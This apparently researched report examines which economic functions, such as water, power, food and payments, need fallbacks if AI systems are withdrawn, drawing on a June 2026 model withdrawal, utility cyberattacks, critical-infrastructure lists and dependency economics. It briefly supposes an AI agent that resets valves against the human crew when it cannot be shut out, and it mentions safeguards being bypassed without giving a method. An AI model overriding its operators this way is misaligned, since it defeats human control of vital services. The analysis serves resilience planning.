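# Which economic functions need a fallback without AI, and at what reduced capacity

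## What is a fallback, and what would it replace?

In continuity planning, a fallback is whatever keeps a service running when its usual equipment is unavailable, such as a diesel generator at a hospital, a paper ledger in a bank, or a worker who opens a valve by hand. Utilities, banks and telephone companies have long kept fallbacks for storms, strikes and broken machinery. Companies that supply power, water, food, payments and communications are now handing parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can become unavailable within hours, so someone has to decide which services must continue without AI and at what reduced level.

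In June 2026 two of the most capable AI models in the world became unavailable within hours. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It had also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check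 a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

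The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Customers in Britain and France lost a working model over a dispute they had no part in. Customers can also lose access under commercial contracts. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in a law firm's July 2026 article on Mondaq, let the company suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive, with no liability for the customer's losses. The lawyers add that hosting the model in a domestic data centre doesn't prevent this, because the supplier can still connect to the data centre and shut the service down.

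The losses from the June withdrawal are harder to estimate. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and few customers can have built much on it.

### The terms, in one small town

One Monday morning in late July 2026, the water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, the city asked residents to use less water, and the town drew on a storage tank. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. The cause was a cyberattack on ordinary industrial controls, so Braham is only an analogy for the loss of AI, but it includes the main parts of a fallback: reduced use, a stored reserve and manual control.

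A **function** is a service that the economy delivers, such as the supply of drinking water. It does not include the utility, pump or controller that delivers the service, because people in Braham need the water however it is supplied. **Withdrawal** means taking an AI system out of use, by choice, by order or because it has failed. A **fallback** is the people, simpler technology and stocks that deliver the function after a withdrawal. Braham's fallback was a crew, manual controls and a tank.

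**Degraded capacity** is the share of normal output that the fallback delivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town of this size normally pumps 200,000 gallons a day and that a crew working by hand can pump 120,000. Degraded capacity is then 60%. If the tank holds 160,000 gallons, it can make up the missing 80,000 gallons a day for two days, but it does not raise degraded capacity. After two days, the town has only 60% of its normal supply unless it finds another source.

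Describing a reduced water supply as a percentage of normal volume leaves out its quality. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities hit in the same wave of attacks issued boil-water notices. A household under such a notice may have all the water it wants but be unable to drink it straight from the tap, so a planner has to state the quality and quantity of the reduced supply separately.

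A fallback does not always deliver less. In March 2026, a ransomware attack in Minot, North Dakota, knocked out the system that operators use to monitor and control a water plant with about 80,000 users. Staff read the gauges by hand for 16 hours, and neither supply nor quality suffered, according to National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). Minot's degraded capacity was therefore 100% by volume, but maintaining it took extra labour. The city also needed more than two weeks to bring up a new server, much longer than staff had to read the gauges by hand.

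### Stopping an AI system and doing without it

Most of the public argument since June has been about how to stop AI, and members of Congress have proposed several shutdown laws. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that a stop is an institutional practice rather than a button, because someone needs the technical means to interrupt the system, the authority to use them, and evidence that justifies doing so. He found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. He concedes that this rate is partly an artefact, since a database of harms will miss many of the cases in which someone intervened in time.

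The ability to work without AI is separate from the ability to shut it down, and it usually belongs to different people. In June Anthropic could stop Fable 5 on the day the order came, but whether a customer could keep working the next morning depended on what that customer had prepared. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, makes the same distinction in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. He says that once a model goes, the organisation that built its work around it has to keep that work going, and he wants continuity planners to treat this as a separate task. ITPro also cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) in real time. An organisation could fix that problem and still have no plan for working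 after a shutdown.

The ability to shut off an AI and the ability to work without it can exist separately, but each is worth less alone. If a utility can halt its pump-scheduling model in a second but employs nobody who can set the pumps, halting the model cuts off the water. Whoever has the power to halt it will hesitate, perhaps for too long. If a utility has a practised crew but nobody can shut its AI agent out of the controls, the agent can reset any valve the crew sets. A function is **withdrawable** when it can continue at an acceptable level after somebody has removed the AI, so the utility needs both a way to shut off the AI and a crew that can take over.

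### How much disappears

What "without AI" means for a utility depends on how much it has lost. To illustrate, suppose the town's water utility has the following equipment, which it may well not have in practice. Office staff draft reports and plan maintenance with a large language model, a text-producing system that runs in a provider's data centre. At the plant, a machine-learning model forecasts demand and picks the cheapest hours to pump. Below it, a programmable controller follows fixed rules, starting the pump when the tank falls to one level and stopping it at another. Outside network links let engineers and suppliers log in remotely.

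The arrangement is plausible. Utilities typically use language models on the business side and predictive models closer to the machinery, according to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate) issued with seven partner bodies in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches.

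**One provider's model.** The June withdrawal was on this scale. The office loses its language model, but the pumps are unaffected. Staff can switch to another provider's model or to an earlier one from the same provider. Anthropic kept all its other models running throughout the June withdrawal. It also uses an earlier model as a routine fallback for Fable 5. When the safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. At this scale, a fallback "without AI" means working without one product and using another AI model instead.

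A government, or the developers acting together, could withdraw **the most capable class of models**, meaning every model above some level of ability. This has not happened, but June came closer to it than the headlines about one company suggest, because OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, as Perez recounts. Anthropic, which is not a neutral party, argued that the standard used against Fable 5 would halt nearly all new releases if regulators applied it across the industry. A contract with a second provider would help little, because that provider would lose its best model too. Older and weaker models would remain. The lawyers on Mondaq recommend them because they expect the risk of a forced shutdown to rise with a model's power, and because many business processes run as well on an older version. This works only while the provider still sells the older version.

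**All machine learning.** Engineers might find a flaw common to systems that learn from data, or an operator might stop trusting them. The operator would then lose the plant's demand forecast as well as the language models, and would be left with conventional automation, in which an engineer has written every rule in advance. The utility's controller would still supply water by filling the tank between its two levels, though it may pump at expensive hours. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate ask operators who connect AI to physical equipment to build in a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to its non-AI systems.

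The same agencies define AI broadly and count fixed-rule control programs as a non-learning kind, although their advice mostly concerns the learning kind. Under that definition, a fallback "without AI" would exclude the controller and much industrial equipment that predates the current boom. For continuity planning, it is sensible to distinguish systems that learn from data from those whose rules a person wrote and can check. "AI" here means the systems that learn.

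Security agencies have planned in the most detail for the withdrawal of **all outside network connections**, though with hackers in mind rather than AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance with the agency's foreign partners, includes a worked example of an imaginary electricity company that cuts itself off in five steps. The company ends remote workers' access to the control systems, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between control systems and office systems, then the less important links to other operators, and finally isolates the vital equipment completely. The agency warns that isolation will trigger manual processes and interrupt communication between systems. Its earlier *CI Fortify* (2025) asked operators to be able to maintain critical services in isolation for three months. Complete physical isolation at every site is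 not feasible for many water utilities, according to *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing body.

Isolation takes away more than the other withdrawals, but it may leave some AI running. The office loses its language model and its suppliers' remote support. The forecasting model keeps working if it runs on a machine inside the plant, unless that machine needs the internet, as some equipment with built-in AI does. An operator may not find out whether its equipment needs the internet until the plant is disconnected. A utility that has practised isolation has therefore rehearsed losing every remote model, but it may never have operated without machine learning.

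| What goes | Another model | An earlier version | Rule-based automation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's model | Available | Available if still on offer | Available | Available |
| The most capable class | Only a weaker one | Available if still on offer | Available | Available |
| All machine learning | Gone | Gone | Available | Available |
| All outside connections | Only if it runs on site | Only if it runs on site | Available if it needs no outside service | Available if they can reach the site |

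"Available" in the table means that the fallback still exists, not that it is adequate. Rule-based automation can fill a water tank but cannot draft a maintenance plan. People can do both, slowly, but no number of clerks could screen a country's card payments for fraud while shoppers wait at the till.

People are also the only fallback available in every row of the table, and in Braham they were what remained after the attackers disabled the rule-based controls. More than 30 Minnesota water systems came under attack that week, and most of the affected utilities kept running by manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. That is encouraging, but it depended on the plants still having manual controls and operators who knew how to use them. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that heavy reliance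 on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A utility that lets its experienced operators go because a forecasting model does their job loses the fallback in the table's last column, and it may not notice until it needs them.

### Two choices

A planner who knows what might be withdrawn, and what would be left, still has to decide which functions need a fallback. The lawyers on Mondaq give the example of an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to register new clients. The firm might tolerate a few days without it, but weeks or months could be disastrous. Few people outside the firm would notice. Planners call a function **critical** when its loss would soon endanger life, public order or the wider economy, as the loss of the water supply would. The US government made a rough choice of this kind in June when it let operators and defenders of critical infrastructure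 have Mythos 5 back first.

The other choice is how much capacity the fallback must have. Whether 60% is enough for the invented town depends on what the missing 40% was used for, since lawns can go without water for longer than a dialysis clinic can. Planners call the lowest output they will accept during a disruption the **minimum service level**. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to start with the customers that other vital services depend on, and to express those customers' needs as a target in physical units, such as million gallons of water a day. Some would set the target at everything the AI delivered and others at bare survival, and the cost of a fallback differs enormously between the two.

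## How do governments decide which functions are critical?

Long before AI was a concern, governments listed the functions they would need to keep running in crises such as bombings, hurricanes and cyberattacks. Planners deciding which functions need a fallback without AI have to borrow from these lists. Most of the borrowing is sound, because losing its water supply harms a town in the same way whatever stopped the pumps. But some of the lists were very bad, and it helps to know why.

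### From facilities to functions

During the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the few industrial sites whose destruction would bring down the enemy's war economy. They repeatedly struggled to find them because the economy as a whole often absorbed even successful strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). After the attacks of September 2001, Congress applied similar thinking to defence. It defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Department of Homeland Security then tried to list these systems and assets.

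The US Department of Homeland Security's National Asset Database held 160 assets in 2003. By 2006, after the department asked states and territories for nominations, it held 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's inspector general concluded that many entries were not obviously critical, and that nobody could be sure the database included the assets that were. Nominators also counted assets differently. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately.

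In 2007 Congress asked for a much shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top level. An asset reaches the top level if its loss would pass a minimum on at least two of four measures: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. The minimums are not public, though the department compares the top level to Hurricane Katrina and the September 2001 attacks.

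Although this list was short enough to use, many of the people who worked with it doubted its value. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, nine of 12 officials at CISA, the agency that keeps the list, questioned its relevance and usefulness, as did all 10 infrastructure stakeholders who gave a view. GAO interviewed a small sample and does not claim that it represents everyone. People in the water sector told the auditors that the list had not helped before a major hurricane in 2017, because it did not account for which facilities depended on which. From 2017 on, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent updates in any one year, even though officials consult the list when they award preparedness grants. CISA has since reviewed the minimums, judged them appropriate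 and added cyberattacks to the scenarios that states can use.

A list of functions avoids the counting problem, because carrying passengers is one function in both San Francisco and New York, however many stations each city has. It also suits fallback planning better, because planners can look for another way to deliver the service instead of guarding one site. But federal agencies still work with both kinds of list, and the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) still defined critical infrastructure as assets and systems.

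### The 55 American functions

In April 2019 CISA published a set of 55 National Critical Functions, sorted into four groups. A function belongs in the set if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety, according to CISA's *National Critical Functions*.

| Group | Number | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
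| Connect | 9 | Sending and receiving data | Internet connections |
| Distribute | 9 | Moving goods, people and utilities | Electricity distribution, cargo transport |
| Manage | 24 | Processes that protect security, health and safety | Hazardous materials, national emergencies |
| Supply | 13 | Materials, goods and services | Clean water, housing, research and development |

CISA took most of the test from the 2001 law but replaced "incapacity or destruction" with wider terms, including "corruption". This matters for AI because an operator may withdraw a system that is still running if it has begun to give wrong answers, or if nobody can tell whether it has. "Corruption" covers that case much better than "destruction" does. Kolasky (2021), who headed the CISA centre responsible for the functions, went further in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* and counted a loss of public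 confidence as a harm in itself, even when the function is working as designed.

The test sets no numerical threshold. CISA settled the list by consulting industry and government partners, so it reflects a consensus about what "debilitating" means. The list is broad. It includes housing, and Defense Daily's *DHS Cyber Agency Releases Set Of 55 Functions Critical To National Security* reported at the time that it also included access to medical records and the conduct of elections. Almost every large part of the economy seems to contribute to at least one of the 55 functions, so the list would give a planner with a limited budget little help in choosing which ones need fallbacks.

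Kolasky suggested two numerical thresholds as illustrations, not rules. CISA could worry about a failure of electricity distribution that costs businesses more than $500 million, or one that leaves 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. The customer threshold is worth trying out on a partial loss.

In an invented example, a utility with 300,000 customers loses an AI system and can serve only two thirds of them at a time. If it leaves the same 100,000 customers without power for three days, it crosses the threshold. If it rotates the cuts so that everyone loses power for eight hours a day, it does not, provided that the 48 hours must be continuous. The total service is the same in both cases. This kind of threshold counts only people who lose service entirely, but a fallback is more likely to reduce service for everyone. Kolasky also proposed starting from the level of performance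 a function must achieve. That is much closer to what a fallback planner needs, but CISA's test does not specify that level.

### Is the American list still in use?

The list still exists in 2026, but its support has weakened. CISA still had its page on the functions online in November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service described the framework in the present tense in March 2026. But in the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Trump called the federal government's various sets of functions "overlapping and overbroad", named the National Critical Functions as one of six, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security until March 2026 to propose changes.

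The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, does not mention the National Critical Functions. It divides resilience into four broad domains and promises a National Risk Register, which under the 2025 order is supposed to quantify the risks to infrastructure. The strategy commits the government to preserving payments but does not state how much payment capacity must be preserved. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration has also proposed to cut more than half of the $64 million budget for a branch of the centre responsible for the functions list.

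Even before this, most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed had taken no part in the framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its purpose. CISA replied that it had designed the functions for national analysis, so people with local duties were the least likely to know them. GAO asked CISA to write down the framework's goals, but CISA had not done so by June 2024. A planner can still use the 55 functions as a checklist, but cannot count on anyone to keep it up to date.

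Others may also use such a list for a purpose its makers did not intend. In March 2020 CISA issued guidance on critical infrastructure workers to help states decide whom to exempt from orders that closed workplaces during the pandemic. CISA described it as advisory, but some states gave it legal force by writing it into their closure rules, and some business leaders cited it as authority to stay open. Labour groups and local officials disputed some of those claims, according to the Congressional Research Service, and state and local authorities had to settle the disputes.

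Businesses argued that they belonged on the 2020 list because being on it brought a privilege. A list of functions that need a fallback without AI would more likely bring costs, such as spare staff and manual controls, so some companies would argue that they were not critical.

### Europe's six criteria

The European Union attaches such duties to its lists. Its earlier rules covered only energy and transport infrastructure whose loss would affect at least two member states, and dealt only with protecting that infrastructure, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2020)829* (2022). In December 2022 it replaced those rules with the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which starts from essential services, defined as those crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

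The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists the services. Each national government then names the "critical entities", the public or private organisations that provide a listed service and whose failure would have a "significant disruptive effect". Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name them. An organisation must assess its risks within nine months of learning that it is critical. Ten months after learning this, it must also meet the directive's other duties, including measures to resume service after an incident.

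To decide whether a disruption is significant, a government has to consider six criteria, set out in Article 7:

- how many users rely on the organisation's service
- how far other sectors depend on the service
- how severe and how long the effects could be on the economy, society, the environment, public safety or health
- the organisation's market share
- the area that an incident could affect, including other countries and isolated places such as islands
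- how important the organisation is in maintaining a sufficient level of the service, given the alternatives

Article 7 does not weight the criteria. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025) explain how a government might apply them. A count of users can understate a service's importance, because a service with few users may be vital to each of them, as when the user is a hospital. An organisation with a small market share can qualify if nobody else can provide what it does. The Commission suggests judging alternatives by whether people can reach them, how quickly people can start using them, how good they are and what they cost. It regards a disruption as generally more serious when users have no workable alternative, even if there are few users.

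These four tests of an alternative would apply equally well to a fallback without AI. A crew that can run a pump by hand is of little use if it takes a week to assemble, or if the water it delivers needs boiling. The phrase "sufficient level" is also promising, since it implies that a reduced service can still do its job, but Article 7 does not define that level. Governments can set numerical thresholds for any of the six criteria and must report them to the Commission, but they may do so in aggregated form, so the public may never learn how many users a water company needs to have to count as critical.

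### The five functions and one doubtful one

American and European authorities have each picked out a smaller group from their long lists, and the two groups only partly overlap. American officials name four "lifeline functions", whose loss would directly affect infrastructure in many other sectors. GAO lists them as transportation, water, energy and communications. The European Commission gives examples of "life-sustaining services", without which it expects the economy and society to collapse.

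| Function | American lifeline function | European example of a life-sustaining service |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes | Yes |
| Water | Yes | Yes |
| Food | No | Yes |
| Payments | No | No |
| Communications | Yes | No |
| Higher education | No | No |

The European examples are not a complete list, so a "no" in the last column is weak evidence. The difference still makes sense, because the American label depends on how far a failure spreads to other infrastructure, and a grocery shortage does not quickly stop a power station. The European label depends more on what keeps people alive.

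The Article 7 criteria apply to organisations, so they need some adjusting to apply to a whole function. Market share is no longer useful, because all the suppliers of electricity, for example, together hold the entire market. The area affected is the whole country. The remaining criteria are the number of users, the sectors that depend on the function, the severity and duration of the harm, and the alternatives. The judgements that follow are rough.

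Power and water clearly qualify as critical because almost everyone uses both, other sectors cannot work for long without them, and the alternatives are poor. Generators and bottled water are expensive and provide only small quantities, so they help some people for a while.

Food supply is a critical function, although stocks in homes and shops delay the harm from a disruption by some days. Few individual food companies are critical, because customers can usually buy from another. EU governments are supposed to name only food businesses that are engaged exclusively in logistics, wholesale distribution, and large-scale industrial production and processing, and that have a significant national market share. That wording seems to exclude supermarket chains, even though most people get their food from them. A planner who started from the list of critical entities could therefore provide fallbacks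 for warehouses but overlook supermarket checkouts.

Payments appear in neither column of the table, but they rate highly on the criteria. Nearly everyone uses them, and shops, fuel stations and employers rely on them. A ventilator losing power might physically harm someone within minutes, whereas a card failure does harm later, when people cannot buy food or fuel that is in stock. Cash is the obvious alternative. By the Commission's tests, it is quick and cheap for anyone who already has some, but it cannot be used for online purchases. Payments are therefore more critical in a country that has largely given up cash.

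Communications count as critical mainly because other services depend on them, including emergency calls and payment networks. They have better alternatives than water, since a customer who loses one mobile network can often use another, or a landline or a radio. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive also requires governments to name critical entities in banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure, but it exempts those organisations from its resilience duties and leaves them largely to the supervisors who enforce EU financial and cybersecurity rules. A planner looking for fallback requirements for payments or communications would need to start with those rules.

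Higher education is harder to classify. It has many users, and hospitals, engineering firms and schools depend on it for staff. CISA counts research and development among its 55 functions, so the American list covers at least some of what universities do. Cybersecurity Dive describes education as often overlooked in discussions of critical infrastructure, despite some of the most disruptive cyberattacks. But the harm from a closure builds up slowly. Students can make up a lost week in the holidays, while a three-year closure would leave a country short of new nurses, and no alternative could train them quickly.

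Higher education therefore doesn't need a national fallback if AI is withdrawn for days or weeks, although a university hospital does. It does need one if the withdrawal lasts years. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the criticality of infrastructure in general, under the newer approach, as varying with time and circumstances. Users of a list of critical functions need to know how long a disruption the list assumes.

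### What the lists leave out

Government lists of critical functions sort them by the harm their loss would do. A planner also needs to know whether each function would be lost without AI. Suppose a water utility already has a fixed-rule controller to fall back on if its forecasting model fails, but a bank has no fallback for its AI fraud screening. A few hours without water would do more harm than a few hours without card payments, so a government that ranked the two by harm alone would spend on the utility first, even though the money could easily be better spent on the bank.

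Online advertising might shrink drastically without machine learning, because software buys and sells much of it automatically, but hardly anyone would want public money spent on keeping it going. Some news and communication services depend on advertising revenue, which is a reason to examine how they would fund themselves during a long withdrawal of AI, but not to classify advertising itself as a critical function like water supply.

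None of the six European criteria concerns the technology inside a service. Article 7 treats another means of providing the service as an alternative, so a payment processor looks less critical if another can take its customers when it fails. If both processors screen for fraud with the same AI model, each counts as an alternative to the other, even though customers would lose both if the model were withdrawn. A company's dependence on AI can still come up in its own risk assessment, which the European Union requires to cover all relevant risks, but by then the government has already decided which companies to list as critical.

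Thresholds can also miss small organisations that fail together. CISA officials told GAO that an attack on many sites at once could matter nationally even if no single site met the minimum for the priority list. They were discussing cyberattacks and similar threats, but the June withdrawal showed that the same reasoning applies to AI. If 500 water utilities each served 2,000 people and all relied on one model, a threshold of 100,000 customers would miss every one of them, even though together they would supply a million people.

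The American framework can at least account for this kind of dependence. By December 2021 Kolasky's centre had broken the 55 functions down into 3,319 sub-functions to find the systems, equipment and suppliers behind each. Kolasky named dependence on a common technology as a vulnerability, and gave the example of many natural gas compressor stations that all rely on one manufacturer's pumps. A planner could apply the same method to an AI model that many operators rely on. Kolasky did not include AI among his examples of emerging technologies that might change the risks, which were 5G mobile networks and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

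Somebody would have to go through the sub-functions again, record which use machine learning, and find out whether those can run without it. They would also have to trace which functions depend on others, since a function that uses no AI can still fail if it depends on one that does. The companies that run the equipment hold most of this information, and CISA did the original work with their help, through industry councils. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework under which companies and government had discussed infrastructure in confidence. The Department of Homeland Security has since proposed a new system of councils called ANCHOR-CI, Smart Cities Dive reported. Few companies will want to publish which services they could not run without AI, so the inventory may have to wait until they can share that information in private.

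## Which functions do the others depend on?

A fallback for a town's water supply is of little use without one for the electricity that drives the pumps. Nearly every critical function depends on several others, so a planner can't decide about each entry on an official list separately. Some functions deserve a fallback more because other functions depend on them than because of what they deliver to households.

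### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between functions into four types. An ordinary water plant can have all of them:

- **Physical:** the plant needs something that another function produces, such as electricity.
- **Cyber:** it needs information that arrives over a network, such as readings from a distant tank.
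- **Geographic:** one local event can damage the plant and another function together because they stand close to each other, as when a river floods both the pumps and the substation next door.
- **Logical:** the link runs through something else, usually a contract, a rule, a price or somebody's decision. A supplier might stop sending chlorine because the town hasn't paid its bills.

The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) wrote that most analysts concentrate on physical and cyber links and pay less attention to geographic ones, and argued that logical links deserve study too. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports that view. The model and the network were both working, but customers lost access through a logical link, the government's order to Anthropic.

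Utilities that share one AI model have something like a geographic dependence, but they may be a thousand miles apart, so a planner who looks only at a map will miss the connection.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, gas and electricity companies in Texas depended on each other, and neither could supply the other properly. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructed what happened in their inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021).

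Cold began to shut gas wells across Texas and neighbouring states on about 7 February. Some wells froze, and operators closed others to keep them from freezing. Ice formed on wind turbines, and some gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, still had enough generation to meet demand that week.

On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts while more and more power stations were failing. Shortly after midnight the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, began to drop. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered local electricity companies to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of demand, and it soon ordered more. At one point its operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 megawatts of power stations from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts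 by 7 p.m. and lasted nearly three days.

The electricity companies had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, whose power they planned not to cut. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were missing from those lists. When the companies switched off circuits, some of these facilities lost power and produced less gas. Gas-fired power stations then received less fuel, which worsened the electricity shortage. ERCOT, which orders the cuts but doesn't carry them out, had not anticipated this.

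This loop was only part of the problem. FERC and NERC attribute about a fifth of the fall in gas production to lost power (they give both 23.5% and 21.5%), and 58% to freezing and other effects of the weather. The weather also caused some of the power losses, and the inquiry couldn't work out how much came from ERCOT's cuts. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% already had them by 14 February, before ERCOT cut anyone off. Better lists would have helped, but Texas would still have been badly short of electricity.

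The other kinds of dependence did damage too. The cold hit wells and power stations at the same time, a geographic link on a very large scale. Only 29% of the units with fuel problems had firm contracts for both the gas and the pipeline space to carry it, so many of the rest had a weak claim on the available gas. Gas companies could apply for protection from power cuts, but the application form said that it did not cover "field services", and FERC and NERC think this may have deterred producers from applying.

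More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the power cuts. Authorities told over 14 million people to boil their water, partly because power cuts had lowered the pressure in the pipes. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

Adding every gas facility to the protected list would have left fewer customers to share the power cuts. ERCOT's rules reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic emergency cuts, and the companies also had to spare their critical customers. They had so few circuits left that they struggled to rotate the cuts, which is why some people went without power for days while others kept it.

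Texas changed its law that June to require state officials to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. Officials may now treat a gas facility as critical only if it has prepared to operate in a weather emergency, since reserving electricity for a frozen well does little good.

No AI was involved, but a grid operator could create a similar loop by using AI. If it forecasts demand with a model in a data centre that draws power from the same grid, and the data centre isn't on the protected list, a power cut could take away the forecasts the operator is using to manage the cut.

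### How a cheap input can stop production

How much an economy spends on an input is a poor guide to how much output would fall without it. The usual starting point is a 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. It states that in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of the economy. By this rule, if an industry with sales worth 1% of the economy becomes 20% less productive, total output falls by 1% of 20%, or 0.2%.

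That is a good approximation for small changes, but it ignores how easily buyers can switch to something else. Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) extends the theorem to large changes, for which switching and the links between industries both matter. Oil is the standard example. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that sharp rises in oil prices came before almost all US recessions and seem to have mattered more than you would expect from the size of the oil industry. Baqaee and Farhi find that their correction almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

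*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of an economy that spends 1% of its money on gas and then loses 20% of that gas. The damage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms shift from gas to other inputs when gas becomes relatively more expensive. At an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in the relative price of gas leads firms to use 1% less gas relative to other inputs.

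| Elasticity of substitution | What it means | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms switch fairly easily | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | Firms can barely switch | 2.7% |
| 0 | Firms can't switch at all | 20% |

In the last row, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of gas, so losing a fifth of the gas leaves a fifth of the workers and machines idle, even though gas was only 1% of spending. The middle row is surprising because even a very slight ability to switch prevents most of the loss.

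The small loss in the middle row grows sharply if the cut is deeper. With an elasticity of 0.05 and normal output set at 1, output is (0.01 × g^−19 + 0.99)^(−1/19), where g is the fraction of the gas that remains. The loss is 2.7% when g is 0.8 and about 36% when g is 0.5, and output approaches zero as g does. So simple a formula isn't reliable that far from normal conditions, but the direction is right. A company that loses its only AI model has lost all of that input, not a fifth of it, so its output depends much more on how easily it can switch to a substitute.

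### Asking which inputs an industry can do without

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a group of economists in Oxford needed to know which industries would stop if others closed. A model in which firms can't substitute any input for another was too harsh, because a steel mill in such a model would stop without staff lunches just as it would without iron ore. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) argued that the usual models with substitution were also inadequate, at least in their simplest versions.

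They asked industry analysts at the research company IHS Markit to judge, for each industry, whether production could continue for two months without each of its inputs. The analysts rated an input 1 if it was critical, 0.5 if it was important but not critical, and 0 if the industry could manage without it. An earlier version of the work, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), reports 477 critical ratings and 2,338 non-critical ones, nearly five times as many.

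These were the analysts' judgements, not observations, and they considered only one missing input at a time. An industry that can do without either of two inputs may still stop if it loses both. The judgements also depend on the two-month period. A factory with three months of spare parts could run for two months without new ones, but not for a year, while an input that nobody would miss for an afternoon can be vital over two months.

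Still, this is the right question for a fallback planner, and it's easy to ask. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* also counted how often analysts rated each industry as critical to others, which roughly ranks industries by how much depends on them. A planner could repeat the survey, adding AI to the list of inputs and asking about several periods, from an hour to a year.

### The use matters more than the good

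The economist Mancur Olson thought planners were wrong to call any product essential. During the Second World War, Allied analysts decided German arms production depended on ball bearings. From August to October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which provided about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity. According to a VoxEU column on Olson's work, this had almost no effect on German war production. Many machines had ball bearings where plain ones would do, so manufacturers saved the ball bearings for the machines that needed them. The government also moved workers and equipment to new factories elsewhere.

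Olson made the same argument about food in Britain, which imported nearly two thirds of its calories before the war. By 1942 food imports were arriving at half the rate of the war's first months. Yet calories eaten per person stayed almost constant, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Olson wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". A rich country can give up many of its uses of food without anyone going hungry.

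Planners use **essential demand** to mean the part of normal demand that people can't give up without serious harm. If Olson is right, a function can be critical even if most of what it delivers is not, and its fallback can be much smaller than the system it replaces.

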